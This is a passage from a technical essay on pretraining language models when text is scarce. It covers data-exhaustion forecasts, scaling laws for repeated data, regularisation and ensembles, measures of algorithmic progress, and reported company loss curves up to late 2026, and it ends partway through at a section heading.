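Language models mostly avoid overfitting because developers have so much text that they rarely need to repeat it, but that may not last. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. A developer who has more compute than text can train on the same text again, but each extra pass helps less than the one before, and eventually more passes make the model worse.

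### How much public text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started with Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At roughly 4 bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, this gave a median of 510 trillion tokens. They then adjusted this total down, because they judged only 10% to 40% of web text worth training on, and up, because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once.

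Allowing for repeated use of the same text made the estimate of 300 trillion tokens two to five times larger than it would otherwise be. It corresponds to only about 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique text, and the forecast already assumes that training on repeated text works.

The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would pass 300 trillion in 2028, the median date Villalobos and colleagues give for using up the stock of text (80% confidence interval 2026 to 2032). If developers trained small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, using five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the date would move up to 2027. For comparison, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026).

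In 2022 the same research group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. According to *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the newer paper, the group revised this forecast because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as good as books and scientific papers, and because repetition did less damage than expected. Progress would not stop at once if developers used up the stock of text. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, developers who kept the text fixed and only enlarged their models could still gain as much as from a hundredfold increase in compute before the loss levelled off.

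### Effective data

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, to measure the effect of repeating training text. In the largest comparison, they trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens of web text, used once, and another on 44 billion tokens, used four times. Both models processed the same number of tokens, and the loss was only 0.5% higher for the one trained on repeated text.

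They summarised their results with a quantity called effective data, the amount of new text that would have been as useful as the repeated text. If a model has U unique tokens and goes through them R more times after the first pass, then

D_eff = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

R* is a fitted constant, about 15. Each repeat adds roughly 6% less than the previous one, so the first few are nearly as good as new text, but the effective data D_eff can never exceed about 16 times U, however often the text is repeated. Replacing D with D_eff in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the predicted loss.

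| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Value of one more pass, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 36% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 7% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 0.1% |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb for repeating training text. For up to about four epochs, repeated text is almost as useful as new text. Worthwhile gains continue to about 16 epochs, and all gains end at around 40.

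A single pass through the training text can leave a lot unlearned. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on 100 million unique tokens. Using far more parameters and epochs cut the loss by more than half compared with a compute-optimal model trained for one epoch, but it took about 7,000 times as much compute.

The formula wrongly implies that another pass over the text can never hurt. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for 44 epochs, the loss started rising partway through, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss. They expected that suitable regularisation could prevent the rise, but did not test this.

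### Getting the most from 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss could go if the amount of text were fixed but compute were unlimited. They trained models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. A compute-optimal model for that much text would have about 10 million parameters.

With the usual training settings, a model with 300 million parameters improved for several epochs and then got worse. Making the model larger hardly helped, even with the best number of epochs for each size. Ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The lowest loss reached this way was 3.75.

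The usual setting for weight decay is 0.1. Kim and colleagues tuned it at each model size, together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, and found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. Larger models now always did better, and the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This matches a theoretical result for simpler models, in which the right amount of regularisation removes the peak of double descent. The floor of 3.43 is high because it includes the error from having so little text. At 1.4 billion parameters the formula gives 3.47, so a larger model could gain only another 0.04.

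Kim and colleagues got below this floor with ensembles. They trained several models of the same size on the same text, changing only the order of the text and the random starting parameters, and averaged the models' outputs before converting them to probabilities. Three models with 300 million parameters each together reached a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. They cite a theory that a network tends to learn only some of the useful features in its data. Separately trained networks learn different ones, so the average draws on more of them. Consistent with this, large ensembles did best when their members were trained for longer and with less weight decay than the best single model, so that each fitted its text more closely.

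Kim and colleagues expressed the gains as savings in data by estimating how much text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Models, all with strong weight decay | Saving in data | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times | Measured |
| One model of unlimited size | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Measured |
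| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

The headline saving of 5.17 is the limit of a trend fitted to other extrapolated limits, so 3.75 is the safer figure. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves for the different recipes had nearly the same exponent and floor, which would mean that the saving does not depend on the amount of text. With only four dataset sizes, this is little more than a reasonable guess.

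An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of them. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues generated new text with such an ensemble, then trained a single model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. More surprisingly, a model trained on text from one model of the same size also did much better than that model, although no new human text was added.

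They also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. Some of the gain came from better settings, since a smaller batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Strong weight decay did not help here.

### A penalty for overfitting

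In May 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, published a formula in which repetition can do harm. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the runs with one epoch, then used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new. The difference between the actual loss and this prediction is the cost of repetition. In its simplest form, their law is

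L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U.

The first three terms treat repeated text as new, and the last is the overfitting penalty, which has one fitted constant, P. Doubling the parameters or halving the unique text doubles the penalty. Going from 4 epochs to 16 multiplies it by five, because R, the number of repeats, rises from 3 to 15. A version with four constants fits better, and its penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats. Even the simple version describes Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs better than their effective-data formula does.

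The two laws give different advice. With a fixed amount of text and a growing compute budget, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend putting more of the extra compute into epochs than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues agree that some repetition is worthwhile, but beyond a certain budget they recommend a larger model and fewer epochs. They tested this by training the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens:

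| Law | Model at 10^19 FLOP | Perplexity | Model at 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million parameters, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million parameters, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

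Doubling the compute made the models worse under both older laws and better under the new one.

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues took from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, which used a different tokenizer and code. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs, so repeated text can't account for the poor fit. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99%, and with them the earlier data also favoured larger models.

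However, Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice directly, with 25 billion unique tokens and far more compute. They trained one model of the size given by Hoffmann and colleagues' law, and another with 27% fewer parameters for more epochs. The smaller model reached a lower loss. The two tests may not conflict, because the models in the older one had about three or four unique tokens per parameter, while most of those in the table had less than one. The overfitting penalty would therefore have been much smaller in the older test.

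The constant P also lets us compare training methods. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. But when models made only one pass over the data, strong weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget, so it helps only with enough repetition. For 250 million unique tokens, the law predicted that the two settings would reach the same loss at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. At three times that budget, the model with strong weight decay had a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the model with the usual setting.

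### Diffusion models and altered text

Another way to get more out of repeated text is to change the prediction problem on each pass. A diffusion language model does this automatically. Training hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, and the model fills them in using the text on both sides. The next time the passage comes up, different tokens are hidden. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that such models overtake ordinary next-token models when text is scarce.

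Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, suspected that the ordinary models had simply lacked regularisation. They trained both kinds on 100 million tokens, and at 257 million parameters the losses were:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both models and removed the diffusion model's advantage. A diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the figures in the last row don't show that the ordinary model is better. Xu and colleagues had also tuned the settings for the ordinary model and reused its weight decay for the diffusion model. They found the two models comparable at all three sizes they tried.

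Hiding tokens still helped a little when added to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token from both the intact passage and a copy with some tokens hidden. This lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317, which they estimated was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text. The method needs extra compute because the network processes each passage twice.

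Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tried a wider range of alterations on a model with 150 million parameters and 75 million tokens. Without any alterations, the test loss reached its lowest point, 4.015, at epoch 16 and rose from then on. Some changes helped considerably:

- Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best loss to 3.841, while hiding the same share lowered it only to 3.910.
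- Training on half of the passages backwards gave 3.910.
- Asking the model to predict a token up to five places ahead, but usually the very next one, gave 3.870.

The best combination used all three alterations, with only 5% of tokens replaced, and reached 3.805 at epoch 68. The model therefore kept learning from the same text for about four times as long. In other combinations, the alterations interfered with one another. Replacing 15% of tokens while also training the model to predict more distant ones gave 3.995, hardly better than no alterations, probably because the random tokens damaged the context needed for the harder predictions.

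Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, so the objection that Xu and colleagues raised against the diffusion comparison could also be raised here. The improvement of 0.21 may be much smaller in a model that already has strong weight decay. Chen and colleagues also tested only one model size and one amount of text.

### Training first on data that isn't language

If human text is scarce, programs can generate unlimited data of other kinds. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on such data before any ordinary text, in the hope that it will learn generally useful skills, such as keeping track of nested structure. One kind of data consists of sequences of many types of brackets, in which every opened bracket must eventually be closed. Another comes from cellular automata, which are grids where a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its neighbours. Earlier studies had reported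 perplexities up to 8.6% lower after training on automata.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues reproduced one of these gains, a 5.4% reduction in perplexity, in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (October 2026). They then changed the size of the random numbers used as the embeddings' starting values. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0% and removed the difference between it and the pre-pretrained model. The original gain seems to have come largely from making up for poor starting values.

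In the same study, with 100 million tokens of text and a fixed compute budget, using the whole budget to repeat the text gave a lower loss than using any part of it for pre-pretraining on generated data. When pre-pretraining was extra training on top of the same amount of text, it helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens, but the gain had disappeared by 1 billion.

Forgetting may be part of the reason. Once training on ordinary text began, the models quickly lost their ability to predict the earlier data. Mixing that data in throughout training prevented this, but did not significantly improve predictions of ordinary text. Stern and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they don't rule out benefits for narrower skills.

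### The problems of 2012 at a new scale

Language models trained on the same text enough times overfit, as the image networks of the early 2010s did, and the same kinds of remedy work. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, and relied on dropout, altered copies of the training images and averaging the predictions of several networks to get good results. Kim and colleagues point out that their own methods for language models also come from a time when researchers had little data.

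Morris and colleagues measured a storage capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which implies that a model with 300 million parameters can store about 1.1 billion bits. The unpredictable part of Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens comes to about the same amount, and their largest model could have stored it nearly five times over. Similarly, AlexNet could have stored its labels 18 times over by the same estimate. However, Muennighoff and colleagues' model with 8.7 billion parameters had room for only about a quarter of the information in its 44 billion unique tokens, which probably helps explain why four epochs did it so little harm.

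Augmentation is harder to apply to text than to images. A mirror image of a dog is still realistic, but a sentence that contains random words or runs backwards is no longer normal text, so the model has to learn an extra task that it won't face in use. Chen and colleagues found that alterations helped only if they stayed close to ordinary next-token prediction. Rearranging passages so that the model had to fill in a missing middle section lowered the best loss only to 3.947, and the model then overfitted even faster than one trained without alterations.

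For general web text, frontier models are unlikely to face conditions as extreme as those Kim and colleagues studied any time soon. If there are about 100 trillion usable tokens, a model would need more than 80 trillion parameters to store the unpredictable part of that text, nearly 500 times as many as GPT-3 has. Training for a few epochs with moderate regularisation is more realistic, and Muennighoff and colleagues' results are the best guide to that. But data is already very scarce for some languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that only about 100 million tokens remain for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one public web collection.

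We don't yet know whether the newer remedies work in much larger models. In Lovelace and colleagues' simplest law, the penalty depends only on the number of repeats and the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, so a small experiment should predict the penalty in a large one with the same ratio. That may not be true under their better-fitting version, and they say they can't confirm its exponents at frontier scale. The evidence for strong weight decay and ensembles comes from models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. Stern and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the benefit they found at 100 million tokens disappeared with ten times as much text.

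## How much of the gain comes from better data and methods

Besides making each generation of language models larger, developers filter the training text differently, redesign the networks and change the training settings. Any of these changes can improve a model without extra compute. Estimates of their benefit range from the equivalent of less than a tenfold increase in compute to the equivalent of a 22,000-fold increase, largely because researchers have measured them at very different scales.

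### Measuring an efficiency gain

Researchers usually compare two training recipes by the compute each needs to reach the same score. Suppose an old recipe needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^19. The efficiency gain, also called the compute-equivalent gain, is the ratio of the two, or 4.

If both recipes follow power laws with the same exponent and floor, the ratio is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has a larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. To match what the new recipe achieves with compute C, the old one needs an amount proportional to C^(α_new/α_old), so

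efficiency gain ∝ C^(α_new/α_old − 1).

If the exponents are 0.05 and 0.06, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by about four. A small experiment would then badly underestimate the gain in a large run.

How an improvement divides between scale and methods also depends on which change comes first. Suppose a new training recipe alone raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, more compute alone raises it to 55%, and both together raise it to 75%. The recipe adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second. Researchers often credit the recipe with the average of the two, 15 of the 35 points, which is called its Shapley value.

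### Data and model design from 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better data from that of better methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the network design, training algorithm and settings) and a public text corpus, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later corpora, such as UltraFineWeb, were drawn from the whole web and filtered with trained classifiers to keep the text most likely to improve a model.

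They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't fairly compare models trained on different corpora by their loss on one fixed text, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the newest combination needs about a 44th of the compute the oldest needs for the same score, and data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

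Better corpora and better recipes improved scores mostly independently. The sum of a corpus effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better corpus helped old and new recipes about equally.

The benchmark scores were noisy, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random seeds to narrow the uncertainty. The small scale is a bigger problem, since 10^19 FLOP is about one 60,000th of the compute used to train Chinchilla. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 290-million-parameter model on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has that much text, so the comparison mainly measures the quality of the corpora. A much larger run would use up OpenWebText, which would give the newer corpora a further advantage.

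Patel and Han give reasons to expect the opposite. Large models have more capacity to spare for poor text, so they may gain less from filtering. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it, especially when they train frontier models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number, as they often do.

The choice of benchmarks may also make better data look more important than it is. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had made a similar argument, but defined high-quality data as data that suits the tasks developers care about or, more cynically, the benchmarks. A corpus with more quiz-like text could raise OLMES scores without improving performance on other tasks as much.

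The figure of 3.7 probably understates the value of work on model design. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison starts after the most important design change. Patel and Han also point out that much of this work made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting bigger models into memory. An efficiency gain measured in small runs doesn't include that benefit.

### Language models since 2012

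Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, looked at a longer period, using published results instead of new training runs. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and a standard newspaper corpus. They then changed Hoffmann and colleagues' formula so that each parameter and each training token counts for more every year:

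N_eff = N·e^(g(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year, Y₀ a reference year and g the fitted rate of improvement. Training tokens have a similar term with its own rate.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency would have improved by a factor of about 22,000. The compute used in training runs grew by a factor of about a million over the same period. Using Shapley values, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scale and 5–40% to better algorithms. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, for example, larger models accounted for 49% of the improvement, more data for 32% and greater efficiency for 19%.

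The figure of 22,000 times comes from extending a trend, and no pair of models in their data showed a gain close to it. The fit also counts anything that improved over the years, including training text, as progress in algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho wrote that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the progress might be due to data quality.

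### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

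They then trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters with increasing amounts of compute. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one, while the gain from the other changes since 2017 stayed about the same. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs do not change the exponent. These results suggest that this is right for most changes but wrong for the transformer.

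Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan and colleagues' advice | 352 times |
| From that advice to Hoffmann and colleagues' | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| All together | 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total, and both grow with compute. On these estimates, most of the historical gain in efficiency depended on larger compute budgets. For someone training with 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms increased efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better hardware under Moore's law.

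The total is uncertain because it is extrapolated from the curves of very small models. Another version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the total at 6,930 times. Few researchers have tuned large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2 times (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), but their formula assumed that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it could not detect a difference in scaling exponents.

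Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data. They cite a study in which most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own newer corpus. These figures are compatible with Patel and Han's figure of 12, because Patel and Han's comparison runs to 2025, while Gundlach and colleagues' stops in 2023.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% each year. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against that baseline there is no progress.

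Growth in compute inflates the estimated gain much less over short periods than over a decade. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its recipe from the year before would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. At the previous year's budget of 10^25 FLOP, the new recipe would have matched the old one run with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5 times.

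### Image recognition since 2012

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had used a similar method on ImageNet classifiers. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, close to the eight months for language. The confidence interval was 4 to 25 months, so the rates could still differ considerably. Their Shapley values divide the improvement as follows:

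| Comparison | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a large image transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

In the first years after AlexNet, methods mattered more than scale, but scale later mattered more. Early researchers mostly trained on the same ImageNet pictures, so better data can't explain the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Those gains came from better networks and training methods. Efficiency improved at similar rates in image recognition and language modelling, but Patel and Han's results suggest that more of the gain in recent language models came from better training text.

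Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured slower progress on images. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the compute needed halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to the low target. An early network can reach an easy score with moderately more compute, but might need an enormous amount to match a recent one. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.7 months for 88%. The low target can't explain the whole difference, because AlexNet's accuracy was close to 60% and 7.7 months is still less than half of 16. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown's reconstructions of old networks also benefited from newer software.

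### Data quality and the scaling exponents

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* that better data changes the exponents of the scaling law as well as its coefficients. Patel and Han's gain of 12 times may therefore not carry over to frontier models. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues built QualityPajama, a set of 23 datasets made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made 14 of the datasets by filtering the pages, for example to remove offensive text or near-duplicates. The other nine contained text that a language model had rewritten as textbook chapters, questions and answers, or clearer prose, in some cases mixed with the original pages.

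They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the three-part formula to the results for each dataset. All five constants varied between datasets. Among five of the filtered datasets, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.26 to 0.44 and the exponent for data from 0.16 to 0.23. This is evidence against Liu and Gore's view that changes in data don't change the exponents. However, theories that attribute the exponents to the data did not consistently predict the changes, and successive filters sometimes moved an exponent in opposite directions.

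Datasets with larger exponents also tended to have larger coefficients, so a loss curve that falls faster often starts higher. Suppose that at 10^19 FLOP one corpus gives a reducible loss of 1.0 and another gives 1.1, with exponents for compute of 0.15 and 0.17. The second corpus overtakes the first once compute has grown by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 120. A developer who compared them in small runs would choose the first, which is the worse choice for any run above about 10^21 FLOP. Ardalani and colleagues found that their fitted curves often crossed, and they recommend testing datasets at or near the scale of the final run.

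Data quality also affects how large a model should be. At about the compute used for Llama 3.1's largest model, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182. Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20 may therefore be specific to the kind of text they used.

The evidence that exponents change is stronger than the evidence for these particular values. Fitted floors for the same five datasets ranged from 0.05 to 0.50. Some variation is possible because a corpus can affect how well even an unlimited model predicts the test text, but this wide range suggests that the fits estimated the floor poorly, which would shift the exponents. Ardalani and colleagues also report that removing exact duplicates discarded only 17% of the text but cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. That comparison used curves extended as far as 10^35 FLOP, whereas training their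 largest model on their largest amount of text would take about 10^22 FLOP.

Mixing rewritten and original text did better than using either alone, though the best proportions changed with scale.

### The compute behind the Claude models of 2026

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper and now work at Anthropic, described the company's recent experience. McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

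That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, but it is low for a frontier model in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argues more broadly, as 机器之心 reports it, that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it accounts for most of the growth in capabilities, and that total training compute is now a much worse measure of a model's ability than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Rapid gains in efficiency would also help explain Cotra and Denain's finding that OpenAI's pretraining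 loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.

Calculating the gain in efficiency takes more than an upper limit on compute, though. It also requires knowing how much compute an older recipe would need to match the same model. Dividing that gain between better text, better networks and better post-training would require further experiments.

Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The compute reported for one training run leaves out the experiments used to design it, and may leave out the compute used to train and run another model that wrote some of its training text. If the best designs and datasets show their advantage only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues and Ardalani and colleagues found, a developer may need a great deal of compute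 to discover how to train a model efficiently.

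## Whether returns to pretraining have changed, 2022 to 2026

In late 2024, reports spread through the AI industry that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. OpenAI and Anthropic first published their models' losses in November and December 2026, and the losses were still falling. The figures show how fast each company's models improved, but not how much they improved per unit of compute.

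### Three meanings of diminishing returns

"Diminishing returns" can mean that the exponent has shrunk, so that ten times the compute removes a smaller fraction of the reducible loss than before. It can also mean that each further reduction in loss of the same size takes more compute than the last, which is true under any power law. Or it can mean that the loss falls by less each year.

The power law connects all three. If L = L_inf + a·C^(−α), differentiating with respect to time gives

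annual fall in loss = α × (L − L_inf) × g,

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of C. Here C is effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute. A recipe that needs half the compute to reach the same loss doubles it.

With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 and a reducible loss of 0.3, the loss falls at a rate of 0.12 a year if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but only 0.04 if it doubles each year. A company that slows its spending will therefore see slower progress even though the exponent is the same.

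Losses and dates are enough to show that annual gains have slowed, but showing that the exponent has changed requires training models with one recipe at many compute budgets, estimating the loss floor, and comparing the slope with an older one. In much of the debate in 2024 and 2025, people cited slower or smaller gains as evidence for claims about the scaling law itself.

### The case for a plateau in 2024 and 2025

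In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on Orion, OpenAI's next large model. Employees who had tried it said it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some doubted that it was reliably better at programming. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told Reuters that month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December, he said pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end", because compute was growing but there was only one internet.

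In his talk, Sutskever made a forecast about the supply of text. If developers can't get more text, the error from limited data stops shrinking, and a larger model can reduce only the error from limited model size. Progress could then slow even if the scaling-law exponents stayed the same.

The reports about Orion don't show a change in the exponents either, because Orion should have improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 even if the exponents stayed the same. GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25, or 67 times as much. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that Orion took roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. With an unchanged exponent of 0.178, the 67-fold increase removes 53% of GPT-3's reducible loss. A further tenfold increase removes 34% of what remains, or 16% of GPT-3's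 reducible loss. On these figures, the step from GPT-4 to Orion would be less than a third as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the model was huge and expensive and would not top the benchmarks. It cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and did worse than OpenAI's smaller reasoning models on mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI withdrew the model from its API that July. Nobody outside OpenAI knew GPT-4.5's pretraining loss, so the many commentators who took all this as confirmation that scaling had stopped working were judging a finished product and its price.

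### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses on 22 November 2026 to support a proposal for shared limits on AI development. OpenAI measured them on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the values from the chart:

| Date | Model | Loss |
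|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and 5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and 5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
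| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 |

If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.68 for GPT-3.5 to 2.14 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The loss dropped by 0.073 in the first year, by only 0.025 over the next 33 months, and then by 0.127 in 11 months.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining did slow for OpenAI's main models in those years, but the slowdown did not last.

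### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

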